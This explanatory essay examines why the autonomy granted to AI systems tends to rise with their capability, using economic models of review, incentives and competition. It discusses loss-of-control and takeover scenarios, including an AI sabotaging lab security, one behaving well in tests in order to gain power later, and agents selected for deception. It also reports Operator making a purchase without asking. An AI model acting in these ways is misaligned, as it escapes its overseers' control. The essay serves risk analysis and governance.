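# Why the autonomy granted to AI systems tends to rise with their capability

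## What the claim says and why it matters

An AI system's autonomy is how much it decides and does without a person approving each step. Engineers have graded autonomy for decades. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank graded it in 1978 for remote-controlled undersea machines, and the car industry sorts driving systems into levels set by the engineering society SAE. The subject became more important with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan a task and carry it out through software tools. Many people who study these agents expect companies, governments and individuals to let the agents do more without supervision as the models improve.

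The technology allows a deployer, meaning the person, firm or state that puts an AI system to use, to keep even a very strong system without tools and have a reviewer check everything it produces. The claim is that deployers tend not to do this, and do it less as the systems get better.

### One model in two settings

Suppose a company asks a language model to cut its cloud-computing bill. In a chat window, the model reads the figures an employee pastes in and suggests changes. The employee decides which ones make sense and carries them out. Now suppose the company gives the same model a login to its cloud account, a budget of $5,000 a month and a standing instruction to keep costs down. The model can now shut off servers, sign up for a cheaper plan and move data overnight. Its capability is the same in both settings, because capability is what a system could do given the means and a fair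 chance, whether or not anyone lets it.

The login and the budget are affordances, which are means of acting on the world. A permission authorises a system to use an affordance in a certain way. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) give the example of a social media site. A system that can open the site has the affordance, but it may have permission only to read posts and not to publish them. Permission to publish is useless to a system that cannot reach the site.

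A limit on an AI system can be a technical lock or just an instruction. Stix and colleagues recount a case in which a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator just to find the cheapest option for a purchase. The agent had the means to pay, with no technical lock to stop it, and it made the purchase even though OpenAI had trained it to ask before taking irreversible steps.

Autonomy can vary even when affordances do not. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools, computer and request stay the same, and only the user's role changes. At the lowest level of autonomy, the user is an operator, who plans the work while the agent suggests search terms. At higher levels, the user becomes a collaborator, then a consultant whom the agent asks for direction, then an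 approver, and finally an observer. People in the field often distinguish more coarsely between a human in the loop, who must approve an action before it happens, and a human on the loop, who watches the system act and can intervene.

An agent with few tools can still be highly autonomous. Feng and colleagues give the example of one that can use only a calculator but runs all day with nobody watching. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) point out in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that a system gains autonomy only as outside direction or oversight becomes rarer or weaker. This can happen without anyone changing the settings. If a reviewer clicks "approve" two hundred times a day without reading, the oversight is nominal rather than effective, because it would not catch an error.

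### Learning before the stakes are high

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three conditions for losing control of an AI system in a way that is extremely costly or impossible to reverse. The system must have the capabilities to undermine human control, it must have a tendency to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Developers cannot fully predict the first two conditions, but people determine the third when they decide what access and permissions to give the system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people could lose control simply by deciding to release highly agentic systems.

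If deployers could hold a system's power fixed while its capability grew, researchers could put a very capable system where its mistakes would do little harm, watch it for as long as they liked, and learn from its failures before any failure was irreversible. If power grows along with capability, researchers get less chance to learn this way, and perhaps not enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, said that people must get alignment (making an AI system's aims fit human intentions) right on the "first critical try". In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith interprets this try as coming at the first moment when an AI system could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Until then people are safe because the system cannot do this, but afterwards they are safe only if it does not choose to, and nobody can test that choice directly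 without running the risk itself.

This need not end badly. Carlsmith notes that the moon landing worked because engineers had learned enough in lower-stakes settings that resembled the real one. The fear about AI is that people will learn too little from such settings, for instance because a system might behave well during tests in order to gain power later. Carlsmith also thinks it is worth trying to prevent the critical moment altogether by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to any single AI system.

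When people grant AI systems autonomy, they willingly hand over power that a misbehaving system could use. In the first essay of a 2025 series on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith observes that a system can sabotage a laboratory's cybersecurity more easily if it already does most of the security work. Carlsmith places scenarios on a spectrum. At one end, a system being tested in a sealed laboratory escapes and has to seize all its power. At the other, AI systems run the companies, courts and armies before any of them misbehaves. Each grant of autonomy moves the starting point closer to the second scenario.

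*On "first critical tries"* describes not only a single AI system that could take over alone, but also sets of systems that could take over by coordinating, and sets whose separate grabs for power, close together in time, would add up to a takeover. A thousand firms could create such a set even if each granted its own agents only a modest and sensible amount of autonomy.

Freezing all of an AI system's permissions slows the growth of its power but does not stop it, because a more capable system can do more with the same permissions. Even a chat window gives it some power, and a system good enough at manipulation would be dangerous to talk to at any length. Carlsmith argues in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) that the situations in which testing is safe become scarcer as capability grows, unless containment keeps pace.

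### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that autonomy follows capability can mean any of three things:

- (a) Autonomy and capability rise together.
- (b) Capability causes the rise, because a better system raises what a deployer gains by letting go.
- (c) No deployer can hold autonomy down for long.

Testing (a) requires separate measures of autonomy and capability. But according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Autonomy measured this way rises with capability by construction. The compendium also records a disagreement over the concept of autonomy. Morris and colleagues suggested in 2023 that higher levels of autonomy come as capabilities progress, while Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as something the designer sets and would measure it by how much user involvement an agent requires.

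Given a separate measure of autonomy, evidence against (a) would be a run of years in which models improved while the share of actions they took without approval stayed flat or fell. A gap between autonomy and capability, which some call a deployment overhang, would not count against (a), because autonomy can lag far behind what a system could handle and still be rising.

For (b), the timing also has to be right. Autonomy might grow because users get used to a product, or because engineers find better ways to undo mistakes, while the models happen to improve over the same period. Evidence against (b) would include autonomy rising just as fast on an unchanged model, or deployers leaving permissions the same after a large jump in capability even though they stood to gain by widening them.

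A case from the oil industry shows how hard the causes are to separate. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate two systems in use at ExxonMobil, where they work, giving each one score from 1 to 5 for what it can do and another for what it may do. One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It rates 4 for capability but runs at autonomy level 3, with a person approving consequential actions, because a badly supervised repair job could corrupt other data downstream. Zheng and colleagues say the company could also run it at level 2, where it would only recommend repairs, and raise the level as rollback tools mature and confidence grows. The capability rating would stay at 4 throughout, so in their account autonomy can rise as trust and the ability to reverse mistakes improve, without a better model.

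Yet the same scheme also limits autonomy by capability, so a system rated 3 can receive autonomy level 3 at most. When models improve, the limit rises, and some deployers will grant the additional autonomy. That alone could produce the pattern in (a). Capability plays a smaller role in this explanation than in (b), because a higher limit permits more autonomy but doesn't give anyone a reason to grant it.

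A cap on autonomy is a rule or practice that leaves a person in charge even though the AI system could do more alone. It would count against (c) if a deployer kept such a cap through years of improving systems and stayed in business. The evidence would be stronger if its rivals dropped their caps in that time. The claim also needs a number for "for long", because without one a defender of (c) can always answer that the cap has not fallen yet.

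ExxonMobil's other system looks like a candidate. It helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year, and the company allows it only to advise, although it could carry out tasks under supervision. The company has a good reason for this limit, since nobody can undo a sizing mistake once the equipment is down the well. But the limit is recent, and Zheng and colleagues designed the system so that individual workflows could gain autonomy as verification methods mature, so it is weak evidence either way. Those who regard AI as a normal technology, one that institutions absorb at their own pace, would expect many such limits to last.

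### Apollo's *Loss of Control Playbook*

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the report by Stix and colleagues that supplied the social media example, states the claim most fully. Apollo Research tests AI models for deception and related behaviour. Researchers do not agree on which capabilities would let an AI system escape control, which smaller skills make up those capabilities, or at what level they become dangerous. Stix and colleagues therefore focus on three levers that a deployer can adjust today.

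One lever is the deployment context, which covers both the system's use and its surroundings. A system that transliterates archive documents for an army and one that helps select targets are both military, but only the second is in what the playbook calls a high-stakes context. Critical infrastructure and AI research also count as high-stakes. The other levers are affordances, which a deployer should limit to those the task requires, and permissions, which should be as narrow as the task allows. Stix and colleagues would refuse some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

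Stix and colleagues then come close to stating (b) outright. They expect that even deployers who begin with great care will, over time, follow the expected economic gain and grant systems more affordances, more permissions and access to more sensitive settings. Restrictions make a system less useful, and the better the system, the more usefulness a deployer gives up by restricting it. Strategic pressure also pushes deployers to loosen restrictions where firms or states believe that the winner will take everything.

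Stix and colleagues think rising autonomy leads to a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI system has, or could get for itself, enough capability, resources, affordances and permissions to cause a loss of control once something sets it off. By loss of control they mean anything from great damage that people can contain only with difficulty to human extinction, but not small mishaps such as an unwanted purchase. People may create this state by handing over access, or an AI system may create it by exploiting security flaws. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, which no complex technology has fully escaped. They describe each deployment as a roll of the dice because every change of system, setting or permission alters the risk.

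The playbook gives no probabilities, but a made-up example helps. Suppose each change carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster. The chance of having avoided disaster is about 37% after 1,000 changes and below 1% after 5,000. These figures assume that the risk per change never falls. If safeguards halved it every time, the chance of disaster over an endless series of changes would stay under 0.2%. Halving every time is wildly optimistic, but the conclusion does depend on whether safeguards improve faster than exposure accumulates, and the playbook does not settle that. It appeals instead to the precautionary principle, arguing that society should assume a malfunction will happen because nobody can show in advance that one never will. This is a fair reason for care, but it is little help in estimating how likely the disaster is.

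In the playbook, Stix and colleagues call it implausible that society will avoid a state of vulnerability, given the pressures, yet they also urge deployers to avoid it and say the outcome is open. These positions are consistent if the forecast is about society as a whole and the advice is for each deployer. A single careless power grid operator could create that state even if every other deployer kept its caps. The case for catastrophic risk can therefore hold even if (c) is false, so long as *some* deployers in high-stakes settings give up their caps.

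All of this rests on argument rather than measurement. Stix and colleagues call their own case theoretical and give no estimate of risk. They reviewed 130 works and found 12 scenarios concrete enough to plot by severity and persistence, but they did not count how many deployers had widened an agent's permissions, or how long restrictions had lasted before someone lifted them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same pressure, but only as one that deployers "may" face when safeguards are costly or slow to develop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the assessment of loss-of-control risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) says that earlier work offered high-level arguments, speculative scenarios and analyses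 of outside factors, with little systematic assessment of whether AI systems have the capabilities and propensities in question. The playbook's forecast about permissions likewise gives a plausible account of incentives, with no record of actual deployments over time to support it.

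## Models of one deployer: when checking the AI stops paying

The forecast in Apollo's playbook rests on incentives, which can be expressed as arithmetic. The simplest model has one firm with no competitors (rivalry between deployers adds a separate pressure), one AI system, and an employee who can check its output. The firm keeps the employee checking as long as the checks save more than they cost.

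### The review threshold

Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, and L the loss if a wrong output gets through. A reviewer who looks at a wrong output catches the error with probability d, and looking at any output, right or wrong, costs c. The average review then prevents a loss of p × d × L, so it pays when

p × d × L > c, which is the same as p > c / (d × L).

Suppose a firm uses an AI system to process invoices. A review costs $5, the reviewer catches 60% of errors, and an error costs the firm $500. Reviews are worth their cost only if the error rate is above 5 / (0.6 × 500), or about 1.7%. If the system gets 5% of invoices wrong, each review saves $15 on average, which is more than it costs. If a better model lowers the error rate to 1%, each review saves only $3, and the firm saves money by stopping the reviews.

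Errors still get through after the deployer stops checking. On 10,000 invoices, the improved system makes 100 mistakes. Having a reviewer check the invoices would catch about 60 of them and save $30,000, but the reviews would cost $50,000. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) likewise concludes that people will hand some decisions to machines even where human input would have improved the decision.

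The argument so far that better AI leads to more autonomy assumes that L, the cost of an error, stays the same, but better systems tend to get higher-stakes tasks. Suppose the firm is pleased with how the system handles invoices and lets it approve supplier contracts, where an error costs $50,000. The threshold falls to about 0.017%, or one error in 6,000. At an error rate of 1%, each review is now worth $300, and the firm should bring the reviewer back.

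With these costs, review pays whenever the expected loss per output, p × L, is above $8.33. If errors become ten times rarer but each one becomes a hundred times more expensive, the expected loss rises tenfold, and the case for review gets stronger. This calculation doesn't show whether p will fall faster than L rises. On any one task L is roughly fixed, so review should eventually end as errors become rarer. But the firm could drop review on old tasks while keeping it on new ones, so the share of all its AI outputs that a person approves could stay flat for years.

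Two further costs push the other way. One is delay, because an invoice that waits for a reviewer may miss a discount. The other is that reviewers sometimes overturn right answers. If waiting costs w, and a reviewer wrongly overturns a share f of correct outputs at a loss of M each time, review pays only when

p × d × L > c + w + (1 − p) × f × M.

If review adds a delay cost of $2 and spoils 1% of right invoices at $200 each, the threshold rises from 1.7% to about 3%. Unlike the other terms, the loss from spoiled invoices grows as the AI improves, because there are more right answers to spoil. Even a reviewer who worked instantly and for free would do net harm once the error rate fell below about 0.7%. That figure stays the same even if the stakes are a hundred times higher, provided the loss from a missed error (L) and the loss from a spoiled right answer (M) both rise by that factor.

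Many reviewers give an AI too little credit. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* reports a study of several hundred radiologists by Alex Moehring of Purdue University and collaborators. The AI tool alone did better than roughly three-quarters of the radiologists, yet radiologists with access to it performed about the same on average as those without. Those with access tended to give its predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment.

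In this model, autonomy therefore rises only if errors become rarer faster than they become costlier, and reviewers don't become cheaper or better at catching errors fast enough to make up the difference. It can also rise for bad reasons. If the system's mistakes become subtle and the reviewer catches only 20% of them, the invoice threshold rises to 5%, and the firm stops checking at an error rate where it would once have paid for review. L is only the firm's own loss, so if customers bear nine-tenths of the damage from a wrong invoice, the threshold is ten times higher.

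### What an average error rate hides

A firm can review some invoices and skip others. Suppose half of the invoices come from regular suppliers, where the system errs 0.1% of the time, and half from new ones, where it errs 3% of the time. The average is 1.55%, below the threshold of 1.7%, so a manager who looked only at the average would stop all review. But checking a new supplier's invoice is worth $9, which is still more than the check costs. In the same Wharton discussion, Gérard Cachon, an economist at the school, describes the ability to tell such cases apart as a very valuable skill, separate from reviewing or correcting AI output. A reviewer can do more useful work when an AI's errors fall in predictable places than when they are random, even if the error rate is the same.

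Errors also cluster. A coding agent that misreads a test may edit the wrong file, then make further errors because of the result. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) tests for this pattern in two archives of agent behaviour, one of coding sessions and one of 950 runs on multi-step tasks. In both, a model that included earlier incidents predicted later ones better than a matched model without that history. Yan and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and their labels for the coding errors are provisional. If errors do cluster, a deployer gains more from checking just after a mistake. For example, if the error rate jumps from its usual 1% to 5%, the value of reviewing an invoice rises from $3 to $15.

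Yan and colleagues went on to model a supervisor who can take control from an agent and give it back, with a penalty for each handover. In their simulations, a learned switching policy did better than either permanent human control or permanent autonomy. So even a deployer who is only trying to keep costs down may withdraw autonomy temporarily.

Checking can also be worthwhile for what it teaches. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) simulates a workflow with several specialised stages and too few reviewers to cover them all, where each review improves both the reviewer's expertise and the AI's capability. If that learning is worth, say, $3 per invoice, the threshold drops from 1.7% to about 0.7%. A firm that looks only at this quarter's errors will leave out the $3.

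However, people may learn less from checking the AI as it gets better. *The Institutional Window* (2026) sets out a model in which people sharpen their skills by diagnosing the AI's failures and lose them on cases where they are not engaged. If the rates of gain and loss are equal and the AI fails on 10% of cases, people must work about 91% of cases themselves just to maintain their skills. If it fails on 1%, they must work 99%. These figures assume that checking a correct output teaches nothing. *The Institutional Window* relaxes that assumption and finds that the required share still rises as the AI improves, unless checking a correct output teaches as much as diagnosing a failure. But the rise can be much smaller. If a correct output teaches half as much as a failure, the same drop in the failure rate raises the required share from about 65% to about 66%, probably too small a change for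 a hospital or bank to notice. Experiments are therefore needed to show how far d decays in practice.

These calculations assume that the firm knows p. If it believes the error rate is 1% when it is really 3%, it skips reviews worth $9 each to save $5 each. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with limited time who misjudges an AI. As the AI improves, a worker who judges it correctly spends less effort on each project and completes more of them, so the joint result improves. A worker who overrates the AI cuts effort too much, and over some range a better AI makes the joint result worse. If the worker underrates the AI, the joint result still improves, but more slowly.

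Such mistakes can last because the deployer learns about errors largely by looking for them. A deployer who stops checking also stops collecting the evidence that would show whether stopping was wise. Qi and Wang review a related model by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2026), in which people who supervise a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are.

### Paying someone to look

The firm's threshold leaves out the employee who usually does the checking, and who has a threshold too. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept an AI's recommendation or work out the answer, which takes effort. The person should rationally accept the recommendation of even an AI that is less accurate than they are, as long as the gap in accuracy is smaller than the amount they would pay to avoid the effort divided by the amount they gain from being right rather than wrong.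 If an employee would pay $2 to avoid the effort and gains $20 from being right rather than wrong, they will accept recommendations from an AI that is up to ten percentage points less accurate than they are.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give the employee three options: do the task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. Their formula for the value of checking uses the same terms as the simple threshold (the AI's error rate, the chance of detection, the value at stake and the effort of checking). They add that the employee's stakes differ from the employer's and that the employee's behaviour changes abruptly. For a given level of checking, the employee's payoff is linear in the share of work delegated, so the best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing.

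Huang and colleagues' illustrative numbers show how this can go wrong. A worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. At these settings, a fast worker (one whose effort subtracts 1 unit from the payoff of each task) who is poor at spotting AI errors does better by hand. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the worker's payoff is 3.8 units from delegating without any check and 3.5 from doing the work, so the worker hands over everything. For the employer, who cares more about success and less about the worker's effort, the value of the job falls from 7.2 units to 6.2. The firm ends up with more AI autonomy than it wanted, even though nobody was biased or misinformed.

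An employer who foresees this can offer a reward for correct results. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 why that reward must keep growing as the AI improves, a problem they named the human–AI contracting paradox. Suppose the AI errs with probability p, careful checking takes effort that the reviewer values at e, and the firm cannot see whether the reviewer checked. The firm pays a bonus B whenever the final result is right. A reviewer who catches every error always collects the bonus, while one who approves everything unread collects it with probability 1 − p. Checking therefore earns the reviewer only an extra p × B on average. It is worthwhile only if B is at least e / p, so the minimum bonus grows tenfold when errors become ten times rarer.

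With e at $5 and an error rate p of 1%, the bonus is $500 per output. At an error rate of 0.1%, it is $5,000. If the reviewer catches only a share d of the errors, the bonus becomes e / (p × d), so a 60% catch rate raises the two figures to about $833 and $8,333. The firm pays the bonus whenever an output is right, which is almost always.

In the supplier contracts example, an error costs $50,000. At an error rate of 1%, a check is worth $300 to the firm and costs the reviewer only $5 in effort, so both could gain from it. But the firm would have to pay an $833 bonus to ensure the check is done, so it will go without. If the firm can motivate its reviewer only with such a bonus, the error rate below which it stops checking contracts rises from 0.017% to about 1.7%. That is the same threshold as for $500 invoices, so the incentive problem cancels the whole effect of raising the stakes a hundredfold.

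Yin, Su and Li (2026) extend the e / p analysis to other contracts in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, treating Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of their own. They prove that under any scheme in which pay rises linearly with the number of correct results, including schemes that spot-check a random sample, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1 / p. For more elaborate schemes based on accuracy, they prove only that pay must grow without limit, at least as fast as the logarithm of 1 / p. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% then raises the minimum pay for a risk-neutral reviewer by half, compared with a tenfold rise under linear schemes. The tenfold figure is right for simple bonuses, but these proofs don't establish it for all contracts.

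The result also depends on the assumption by Yin and colleagues that the firm cannot take money from the reviewer. If the firm could pay about $8.33 per contract and charge an $833 fine for every missed error, an honest reviewer would net the $5 that the effort costs, and the firm would pay only that net amount. Few people would accept a job on those terms, and the fine would have to grow as errors got rarer. A firm that can observe effort directly, for example by requiring reviewers to write out their reasoning, also avoids the paradox.

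Yin and colleagues propose a neater solution. The firm deliberately plants errors in the AI's output on a small share of tasks where it already knows the answer, and pays the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. If the firm plants errors in 5% of outputs and the reviewer catches 60% of them, a bonus of about $167 is enough to motivate the reviewer, and the expected payment is $5 per output however good the AI becomes. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey data and protein data, but used an assumed formula for human effort instead of actual reviewers. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, which will be hardest to achieve when the AI's remaining errors are ones nobody anticipated.

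Planted errors make checking affordable only where it is worth the effort. On the $500 invoices at a 1% error rate, a review is worth $3 but costs $5 in effort, so no pay scheme can make it worthwhile.

The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, in its account of Bastani and Cachon's work, lists three responses for a firm that neither pays the bonus nor plants errors. The firm may limit or delay its adoption of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Only the second response raises autonomy. The paradox is an argument that supervised AI becomes unstable, and it leaves open which response the firm will choose.

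A firm may also keep the reviewer but stop requiring review. In Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, a careful worker always produces good output and a careless one does so with probability q. The wage needed to keep the worker careful is the difference in effort cost divided by 1 − q, which is the e / p formula again. Fahn and colleagues assume that AI makes a passable job much easier but an excellent job only slightly easier, so the difference in effort grows and the wage rises. The firm may then redesign the position as a low-paid one that involves little judgment or verification. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a similar effect in investment projects. Better AI makes success more likely even if the worker shirks, so the firm must pay more for effort.

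### Formal and real authority

Economists have terms for this situation. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions and depends on who has the information.

Their model has a boss, a subordinate and a set of possible projects. At first neither knows what any project would yield, and some projects are so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. Each can make an effort to find out. If the boss learns the payoffs, the boss picks the project he or she prefers. If only the subordinate learns them, the subordinate recommends a favourite, and the boss approves it if their interests overlap enough, because the alternative is to do nothing. In that case the subordinate has effectively chosen the project, although the boss kept the right to refuse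 it.

Aghion and Tirole list conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, among them an overloaded boss and urgent decisions. Both fit rather well when a person supervises fast software agents. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI, arguing that a system that draws up the list of options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. In terms of the review threshold, a reviewer whose d has fallen to zero has only formal authority.

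This makes autonomy harder to measure. Counting permissions, or decisions that require a signature, measures only formal authority, which could stay level for a decade while real authority shifted steadily to the AI.

Aghion and Tirole also identify a trade-off. Giving a subordinate more real authority encourages initiative, because the boss is less likely to overrule the result, but it reduces the boss's control. An AI system does not need that encouragement, so one of the two classic reasons to delegate mostly no longer applies. The other reason, that the delegate knows more, gets stronger as the AI improves. The people who work alongside the AI still need encouragement to show initiative.

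### Why a firm might want a worse AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adds an AI to Aghion and Tirole's model. The AI requires no effort from the boss and finds the best project for the firm with probability E. The firm must decide whether the AI or a human employee has the final say. The employee can also search for good projects, which takes effort, but prefers projects somewhat worse for the firm.

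When the AI has the final say, the employee's search matters only if the AI finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. As the AI improves, the employee has less reason to search and is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". Effort also falls when the employee has the final say, because the employee can rely on the AI if their own search fails, but it never falls as far.

In one of the paper's worked cases, the employee's effort under AI authority equals 1 − E, where E is the probability that the AI finds the best project. The employee's favourite project is worth 80% as much to the firm as the best one. Without an AI, the employee searches with full effort and the firm gets 0.80 of the possible value. If the firm adds an AI that finds the best project 37.5% of the time and gives it the final say, the employee's effort drops to 62.5% and the firm gets only 0.69. The AI has to succeed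 75% of the time for the firm to get 0.80 again. At 90% the firm gets 0.91, and with a perfect AI it gets the full value.

So in the middle of the range the firm may prefer a less accurate system than it could have, or none at all. Athey and colleagues call one such choice "unreliable AI". They also describe an "antagonistic AI", which the firm biases towards options the employee dislikes, so that the employee works harder to avoid them. This result follows from the model's assumptions, though it is hard to imagine a manager ordering such a system.

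The effect occurs only if human effort drops fairly sharply as the AI improves. Athey and colleagues show that the firm always wants the better AI if the employee's effort responds only a little to the AI's quality, or if the employee's interests are far enough from the firm's. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua later ran an experiment with recruiters to examine how sharply effort drops.

In the model, the firm should give a highly capable AI the final say, however hard the employee would otherwise have worked. This holds once the AI finds the best project at least as often as the fraction of value that the employee's favourite delivers (80% in the example). A firm that withholds autonomy only to keep people alert will grant it once the AI is good enough that the firm no longer needs them to be alert.

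### When a person is the cheaper delegate

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind make a contrary argument in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They borrow from transaction cost economics, the theory that firms exist because arranging and monitoring work through outside contracts is expensive. They expect AI delegates to need less negotiation and be easier to monitor on routine tasks, but argue that for high-consequence tasks in critical domains, rigorous monitoring and assurance may cost so much that a human is the more cost-effective delegate.

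This is one passage in a long framework paper, with no model or data behind it. But it corrects something in the threshold model, which asks only whether to check the AI and never whether to use it. Some made-up numbers can fill the gap. An error on a contract costs $50,000. A human expert charges $40 per contract and gets 0.2% of them wrong. The AI costs $1 to run, and a proper check of its work costs $60, more than the expert's fee, because the checker must reconstruct reasoning that the expert would have done once. The check catches 60% of errors. The total cost per contract, including expected losses, is then:

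| AI error rate | Human expert | AI with review | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $140 | $161 | $251 |
| 0.3% | $140 | $121 | $151 |
| 0.1% | $140 | $81 | $51 |

At an error rate of 0.5%, the argument of Tomašev and colleagues holds and the firm keeps the human. As the AI improves, the cheapest arrangement becomes first an AI with a reviewer, then an AI without one.

These numbers would change with two features of a task that Tomašev and colleagues emphasise, verifiability and reversibility. Software can check a mathematical proof or formally verified code at almost no cost, so an AI's work on such tasks can be checked without a human reviewer. Reversibility affects L, which is far higher for a completed trade than for a draft email the firm can still recall. It is also why ExxonMobil lets one of its systems only advise.

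The cost of monitoring also determines whether there is a supervised stage. If a check costs $100 instead of $60, AI with review is never the cheapest option at any error rate. The firm keeps its human expert until the AI's error rate falls to about 0.28%, then switches directly to an AI that works alone.

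## Arguments and models of competition between firms and between states

A firm with no rivals can keep a reviewer it no longer needs, and it loses only what the reviews cost. A firm with rivals may also lose customers to a competitor that has stopped reviewing and cut its prices. The argument that competition pushes autonomy up has four steps:

1. Letting an AI system act without approval saves money or time.
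2. Rivals can make the same change.
3. A firm that keeps its reviewers while its rivals drop theirs loses ground.
4. Cautious firms therefore become less cautious, or shrink, until little review is left.

As AI systems get faster, dropping human review saves a larger share of the time a job takes. Carlsmith (2021) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a company could split a complex job among several systems and have people do some parts as a check, but expects those slower people to hold the whole system back more and more. If an agent does a job in 100 minutes and a person reviews it in 10, dropping the review saves 9% of the total time. If a later agent does the job in one minute, dropping the same review saves 91%. The saving is smaller if reviewers get faster too, for instance by using AI to help.

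When one firm hands work to AI, rivals can often copy the change quickly because much of it is software. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that human expertise takes years to train, whereas a firm can replicate an AI system for the price of the computing power. They expect that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions about investments and supply chains, and they think firms that insist on strict human oversight could become uncompetitive. They base this argument on incentives and give no figures for how far a cautious firm would fall behind.

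Carlsmith illustrates competitive pressure with a thought experiment. Scientists engineer chimpanzees that are much cleverer than humans, confine them to a laboratory and reward them with food for intellectual work. The chimpanzees don't care about helping people and would seize power in some circumstances, but they can design vaccines and plan election campaigns. Carlsmith expects that some people would use them during a pandemic despite the danger. Politicians and companies that refused their help would lose to those that accepted it.

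Competition can reduce caution in two ways. Firms may lower their standards to keep up, which puts more pressure on everyone else. Or they may keep their standards and fall behind, and then, as Carlsmith observes, the least cautious actors may end up with the most powerful systems. If cautious firms shrink, people review a smaller share of AI work, even if no firm has loosened its rules.

Carlsmith doesn't think the argument settles what will happen. Pharmaceutical companies also gain from being first, yet they have not raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because markets, regulators and courts hold them to a high enough minimum standard.

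### A game with two firms

In a simple model, two firms sell the same service, and each decides whether to keep human review of its AI system. If both keep it, each earns 10. If only one drops it, that firm cuts its costs, takes customers from the other and earns 14, while the other earns 4. If both drop it, neither gains customers, lower prices cancel the savings, and errors hurt them both, so each earns 7. The table shows what one firm earns, with a last row for a charge that a court or regulator might impose.

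| The firm's choice | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Keep review | 10 | 4 |
| Drop review | 14 | 7 |
| Drop review and pay a charge of 5 | 9 | 2 |

Without the charge, dropping review is a dominant choice, meaning that a firm earns more by doing it whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore drop review and earn 7, although both would have preferred 10. This can happen even if neither firm is reckless or mistaken about the AI.

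The charge of 5, which could take the form of liability for the errors that get through, reverses the result. If its rival keeps review, a firm now earns 9 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If its rival drops review, the firm earns 2 by dropping it and 4 by keeping it. Keeping review is therefore the dominant choice, so both firms earn 10 and neither pays the charge.

Both firms keep review if the charge is above 4, and both drop it if the charge is below 3. Between 3 and 4, each firm wants to do the opposite of its rival, so one reviews and the other doesn't.

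If customers preferred reviewed work, so that a firm earned only 9 if it alone dropped review, neither firm would want to go first, though each would still drop review if the other did. If the AI were so reliable that both firms earned 12 without review, dropping it would benefit both, so competition does damage in this game only when review is still worth having.

Firms that compete for years may keep review without any charge. Suppose each firm reviews as long as the other does, and stops for good if the other stops. A firm that drops review first earns 4 extra in one quarter and loses 3 in every later quarter. It ends up worse off if it values next quarter's money at more than 4/7 (about 57%) of this quarter's, as nearly all firms do. But this works only if each firm can see whether the other still reviews, and an outsider can hardly tell effective review from nominal review. The arrangement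 is also harder to sustain with twenty firms than with two.

### Selection without a decision

The game assumes that managers calculate what is profitable. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) describes a process that can work without such calculation, arguing that competition among corporations and militaries will favour AI agents that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws on this work and applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. In the case of AI, developers make many different systems, reuse what worked, and win or lose customers.

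Selection works faster when the advantage is larger. Suppose firms without review start with 10% of a market. If they grow by 10% a year while firms with review grow by 5%, they need about 47 years to reach half the market. If they grow by 30% a year instead, they need about 10 years. Selection could therefore leave a cap on autonomy in place for decades where dropping it brings only a small gain, unless managers also imitate the faster-growing firms.

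Lewontin's conditions don't determine which characteristics will spread. If customers leave firms whose agents make expensive mistakes, selection favours well-controlled agents. Hendrycks expects selfish agents usually to have the advantage, but he also proposes constraining AI systems and creating institutions that encourage cooperation, which would change which characteristics selection favours.

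### AI as normal technology

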